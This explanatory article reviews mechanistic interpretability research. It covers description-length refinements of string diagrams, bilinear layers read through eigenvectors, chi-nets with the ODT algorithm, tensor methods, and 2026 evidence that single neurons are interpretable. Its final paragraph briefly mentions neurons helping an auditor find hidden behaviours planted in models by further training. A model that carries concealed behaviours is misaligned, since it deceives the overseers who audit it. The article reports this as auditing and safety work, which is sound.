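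Gauderis and colleagues use refinements to reduce representation complexity. A refinement is a functor R that replaces each box in the old diagram with a new diagram that computes the same function, so that ⟦−⟧ = ⟦−⟧′ ∘ R. They call a refinement compressive if the new model's representation complexity is no higher than the old one's.

### From 2,096 bits to 1,744

Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 features and returns four scores, two for animals and two for colours. The features arrive on three wires, which carry 8, 24 and 32 numbers. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

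The simplest diagram is a single box containing all the weights. In the entangled diagram, a box f turns the first two wires into four numbers. An animal box g takes those four numbers as input, and a colour box h takes them and the third wire. In the refined diagram, the colour box takes only the third wire.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense map | 256 | 3 | 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 |
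| Entangled | 128 + 8 + 72 = 208 | 10 | 1,664 + 160 = 1,824 |
| Refined | 128 + 8 + 64 = 200 | 9 | 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits by removing one wire and the eight weights that h applied to the output of f. This leaves the function unchanged only if those weights had no effect on the colour scores, for example because they were all zero. Gauderis and colleagues stipulate that the learned weights never mixed the two tasks, but the bit count depends only on the sizes of the boxes, so it would be the same if they had.

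The first step also depends on the weights. It works only if 64 of the dense map's weights are already zero, because the dense map can use the third wire to identify animals and the entangled diagram can't. The calculation shows how many bits a simpler structure would save, but a researcher still has to find out whether the network has that structure.

The refined diagram is also not the shortest. Because the classifier is linear, f and g can be merged into one box with 2 × 32 = 64 weights. This leaves 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, for a total of 1,136 bits. But the shorter diagram may be less informative, because it hides the four intermediate numbers, which may be exactly what a researcher wants to study.

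### How closely methods follow the original network

Gauderis and colleagues use refinement to compare existing interpretability methods. Exact equality is rarely practical, so they allow a tolerance. The methods differ in what must match within that tolerance.

| Level | Example | What has to match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc | Saliency maps | No new diagram | Different mechanisms that compute the same function |
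| Architectural | Attention heads | The original diagram, left unchanged | Mechanisms that cross the boundaries of its parts or lie inside one part |
| Piecewise | Transcoders | Each part separately | Patterns that span several parts |
| Global | Attribution graphs | Only the output of the whole network | What each original part does |
| Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, because the model is new | How any existing model works |

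A transcoder is a substitute for one layer, trained to copy that layer's output while using only a few of its own many features at a time. An attribution graph traces how features in different layers contribute to an answer. A weight-sparse transformer has few nonzero weights from the start, so its circuits are small enough to follow.

Further down the table from attention heads, researchers have more freedom to find simple parts but learn less about the original network. For example, a global replacement for the house-price network might predict every price correctly but use a part for "location" that corresponds to nothing in the original. Saliency maps don't really belong on this scale because they involve no diagram.

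The scale also includes methods that may not compress anything. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and 1,000 outputs has 8 million weights. A transcoder with 16,000 features would have 32 million, so at 8 bits per weight its description would be four times as long. It would count as simpler only under a code that gives shorter descriptions when few features are used at once. Gauderis and colleagues let the researcher choose the code, and their main guarantee depends heavily on that choice.

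### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's main theorem is that the shortest description of an explanation is never longer than the total cost L(M, I_S). The proof combines two standard facts about coding. Anyone who has the boxes, the wiring and the translation can work out the explanation, so describing those three things also describes the explanation. The functor guarantees that the boxes and wiring determine the whole.

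However, the theorem doesn't show that refinement shortens the explanation. The explanation of the whole network is I_C applied to the network's function, which an exact refinement leaves unchanged. If I_C also stays the same, so does the explanation, and only the upper limit on its length falls. Refinement can shorten the account of how the parts produce the behaviour. That account is arguably the goal of mechanistic interpretability, but its length is a different quantity from the one the theorem bounds.

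The parsimony criterion then follows directly from defining the total as the sum of the bits for representation and interpretation. A compressive refinement does not increase this total exactly when it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. In the animal example, the refinement saves 80 bits, so it is worthwhile unless the new parts are more than 80 bits harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue, plausibly, that removing a connection between the two tasks doesn't make them harder to interpret. But they have no procedure for measuring, in bits, how hard something is for people to interpret.

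In their abstract, Gauderis and colleagues present a criterion under which compression "theoretically guarantees more concise, human-aligned explanations". The guarantee requires a comonotonic code, meaning that a model whose code is no longer than another's must also be no harder for people to interpret. Finding such a code is difficult because it must already track human understanding. They acknowledge that the code in their own example doesn't meet this condition.

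They give two reasons to think the search for simple parts can succeed. The first is a conjecture, called explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject, though they note that their proofs don't rely on it. The second is a theorem from approximation theory that any efficiently computable function can be built from a manageable number of small functions, each with few inputs. But small parts aren't always informative. A computer running a spreadsheet consists of simple logic gates, but a diagram of several billion gates wouldn't explain the spreadsheet.

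The paper contains no experiment on a trained network. Gauderis and colleagues look to tensor networks for a practical method. These are diagrams in which every box is linear in each of its inputs. Three of them had already helped build an image classifier of this kind from bilinear layers.

### Reading a layer from its weights

In an ordinary layer, the nonlinear function σ acts on a sum of many inputs, so the effect of each input depends on all the others in a way that is hard to read from the weights. Lee Sharkey suggested an alternative in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them:

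g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Many language models already use gated layers of this form, but apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors.

Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a symmetric matrix Q describes it completely. Linear algebra can rewrite this output as

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

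where the vectors vᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contributes separately, so a researcher can start with the largest eigenvalues and ignore those near zero.

Suppose n is 1 when the current word is a negation, and s is 1 when the model expects an unpleasant word next. A neuron that detects both together could compute ns, which is equal to

¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)²

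If only s is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the result is 1. The neuron therefore acts like a logical AND, using one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found a circuit of almost exactly this form in a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. When the model was predicting a word such as "bad" and the current word was "not", the circuit shifted the prediction towards words such as "good". One positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one negative (−0.66) stood out from the rest. An approximation using only those two had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's true activity when the feature was active. The team say they hand-picked this example.

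They also trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. The leading eigenvectors for each digit resembled its strokes, and keeping only a handful barely affected accuracy. Separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors. In models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. They used this pattern to build a mask of edge pixels by hand, and the mask made the model misread digits, which confirmed that the pattern in the weights affected the model's answers.

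Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. On the story data, a bilinear transformer reached a loss of 1.337 (lower is better), while one with the widely used SwiGLU layer reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data and 1.336 after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gated layers as they continued training it. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change. The converted model is a different model, so findings about it may not hold for the original.

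Pearce and colleagues conclude that researchers can interpret even large language models from their weights, but the largest model whose weights they analysed had 335 million parameters. In deep models, they also need meaningful output features to start from, which they get from sparse autoencoders trained on data. The quality of the results depends on that training. For one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation between its features and their two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error hardly changed.

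### Several layers at once

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) stacks bilinear layers into an architecture called a χ-net and analyses all the layers together. Each layer copies its input and passes both copies to a bilinear map. Under the copying rule from the first section, running a layer once and copying the result is equivalent to running the layer twice, on two copies of its input. Applying this rule repeatedly turns a three-layer χ-net into a tree with eight copies of the input image at the bottom. The tree is a tensor network, so researchers can analyse it with linear algebra, while the computer still runs the compact version.

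Each layer doubles the highest power of the inputs that the network can use, so three layers reach the eighth power. Adding a constant input of 1 lets the network use lower powers too.

Their algorithm, ODT, restructures a trained χ-net in three stages:

1. Working upwards, it puts each layer into a standard form and moves whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Working downwards, it finds the directions on each connection that contribute most to the output of the whole network.
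3. It removes the least important directions.

The first two stages leave the function unchanged, so they restructure a real trained network exactly. The third is an approximation.

The team tested χ-nets on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, against ordinary networks that use the common nonlinear function ReLU. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
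|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 88.0 |

The abstract describes the accuracy as equal, but the χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points behind at every depth.

In the three-layer χ-net, ODT could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. A standard method that analyses each layer separately estimated that each connection effectively used between 83 and 229 dimensions, while ODT found between 2 and 13.

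ODT also showed that the first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of the size of their weights came from interactions with the constant input, which amount to ordinary weighted sums. One layer does almost as well as three, which fits this explanation. The nonlinear part is still essential, since a purely linear model scored only 23%. But the size of a weight is an imperfect guide to its importance, because it doesn't reflect how often the relevant inputs occur. The paper's error bound has the same limitation, because it covers changes in the weights rather than in the predictions.

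Some explanations were also more complicated than the pictures of the leading features suggest. For one image of a 3, the feature with the largest positive effect raised the score for 9. The network still answered correctly because many small negative contributions lowered that score. A researcher explaining that answer would have to include most of these small contributions.

Dooms and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and ODT is very hard to scale because its running time grows with the fourth power of a layer's width. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would make each layer take about 65,000 times as long and use about 4,000 times as much memory.

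Later work extends the tensor approach. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) surveys this work and describes two examples. PolySAE adds products of two or three features to a sparse autoencoder, which increases the number of parameters by about 3% on GPT-2 small. TensorLens represents an entire transformer as one tensor. This tensor changes with the input, whereas the matrix of a bilinear layer is the same for every input. For a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 768 numbers each, the TensorLens tensor would have about 590 billion entries. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies bilinear methods to autoencoders.

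Most of this progress didn't need category theory. Sharkey was looking for layers that higher-order tensors could describe, and Pearce and colleagues analysed those layers with standard linear algebra. ODT is based on a decomposition from numerical mathematics. String diagrams were more useful for the χ-net, where they make it easy to unfold the network and prove that the rewriting steps are correct, but physicists have long drawn tensor networks in much the same way. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* warns that the weakest use of tensors in interpretability is "purely notational", citing a paper that uses diagrams to restate an earlier analysis of transformers.

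### Do networks need restructuring?

All this work assumes that a network's original parts are the wrong units for explaining it. Anthropic (2023) took this view of neurons, citing one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find better units.

Several studies in 2026 challenge this view. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Some neurons that look muddled developed in understandable steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what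 counts as one job.

His colleagues provide more direct tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that activates only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

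Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, whose 1% figure appeared in the first section, also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the unrelated password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Facts usually depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

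These results suggest that researchers can often keep what Gauderis and colleagues would call the original diagram and label its parts. That would preserve a direct link to the model and avoid having to train a substitute. The explanation might still be long, because it must also include the connections between the parts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, an explanation of a single prediction could involve 12,800 neurons and the connections between them.

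The number of neurons a model needs also seems to grow with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. This is compatible with the finding that individual neurons are understandable, but understanding each of them may leave a great deal of work to do, so grouping neurons into larger parts could still be useful.

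It is also unclear whether the same techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished architectures. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check this, but expects at least some of the techniques to transfer.

Counting bits could in principle help settle whether neurons, autoencoder features or tensor components make the best parts. Researchers would describe the same trained model in each way, with the same maximum error, and compare the descriptions' total lengths. Gauderis and colleagues provide the definitions for this comparison but haven't made it, and the result would depend on how researchers quantified human understanding.

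Complete decomposition is now less of a priority at Anthropic, one of the laboratories that pursued it. Its interpretability team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of these uses need only a few well-understood parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected individual neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons were usually less accurate detectors than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.
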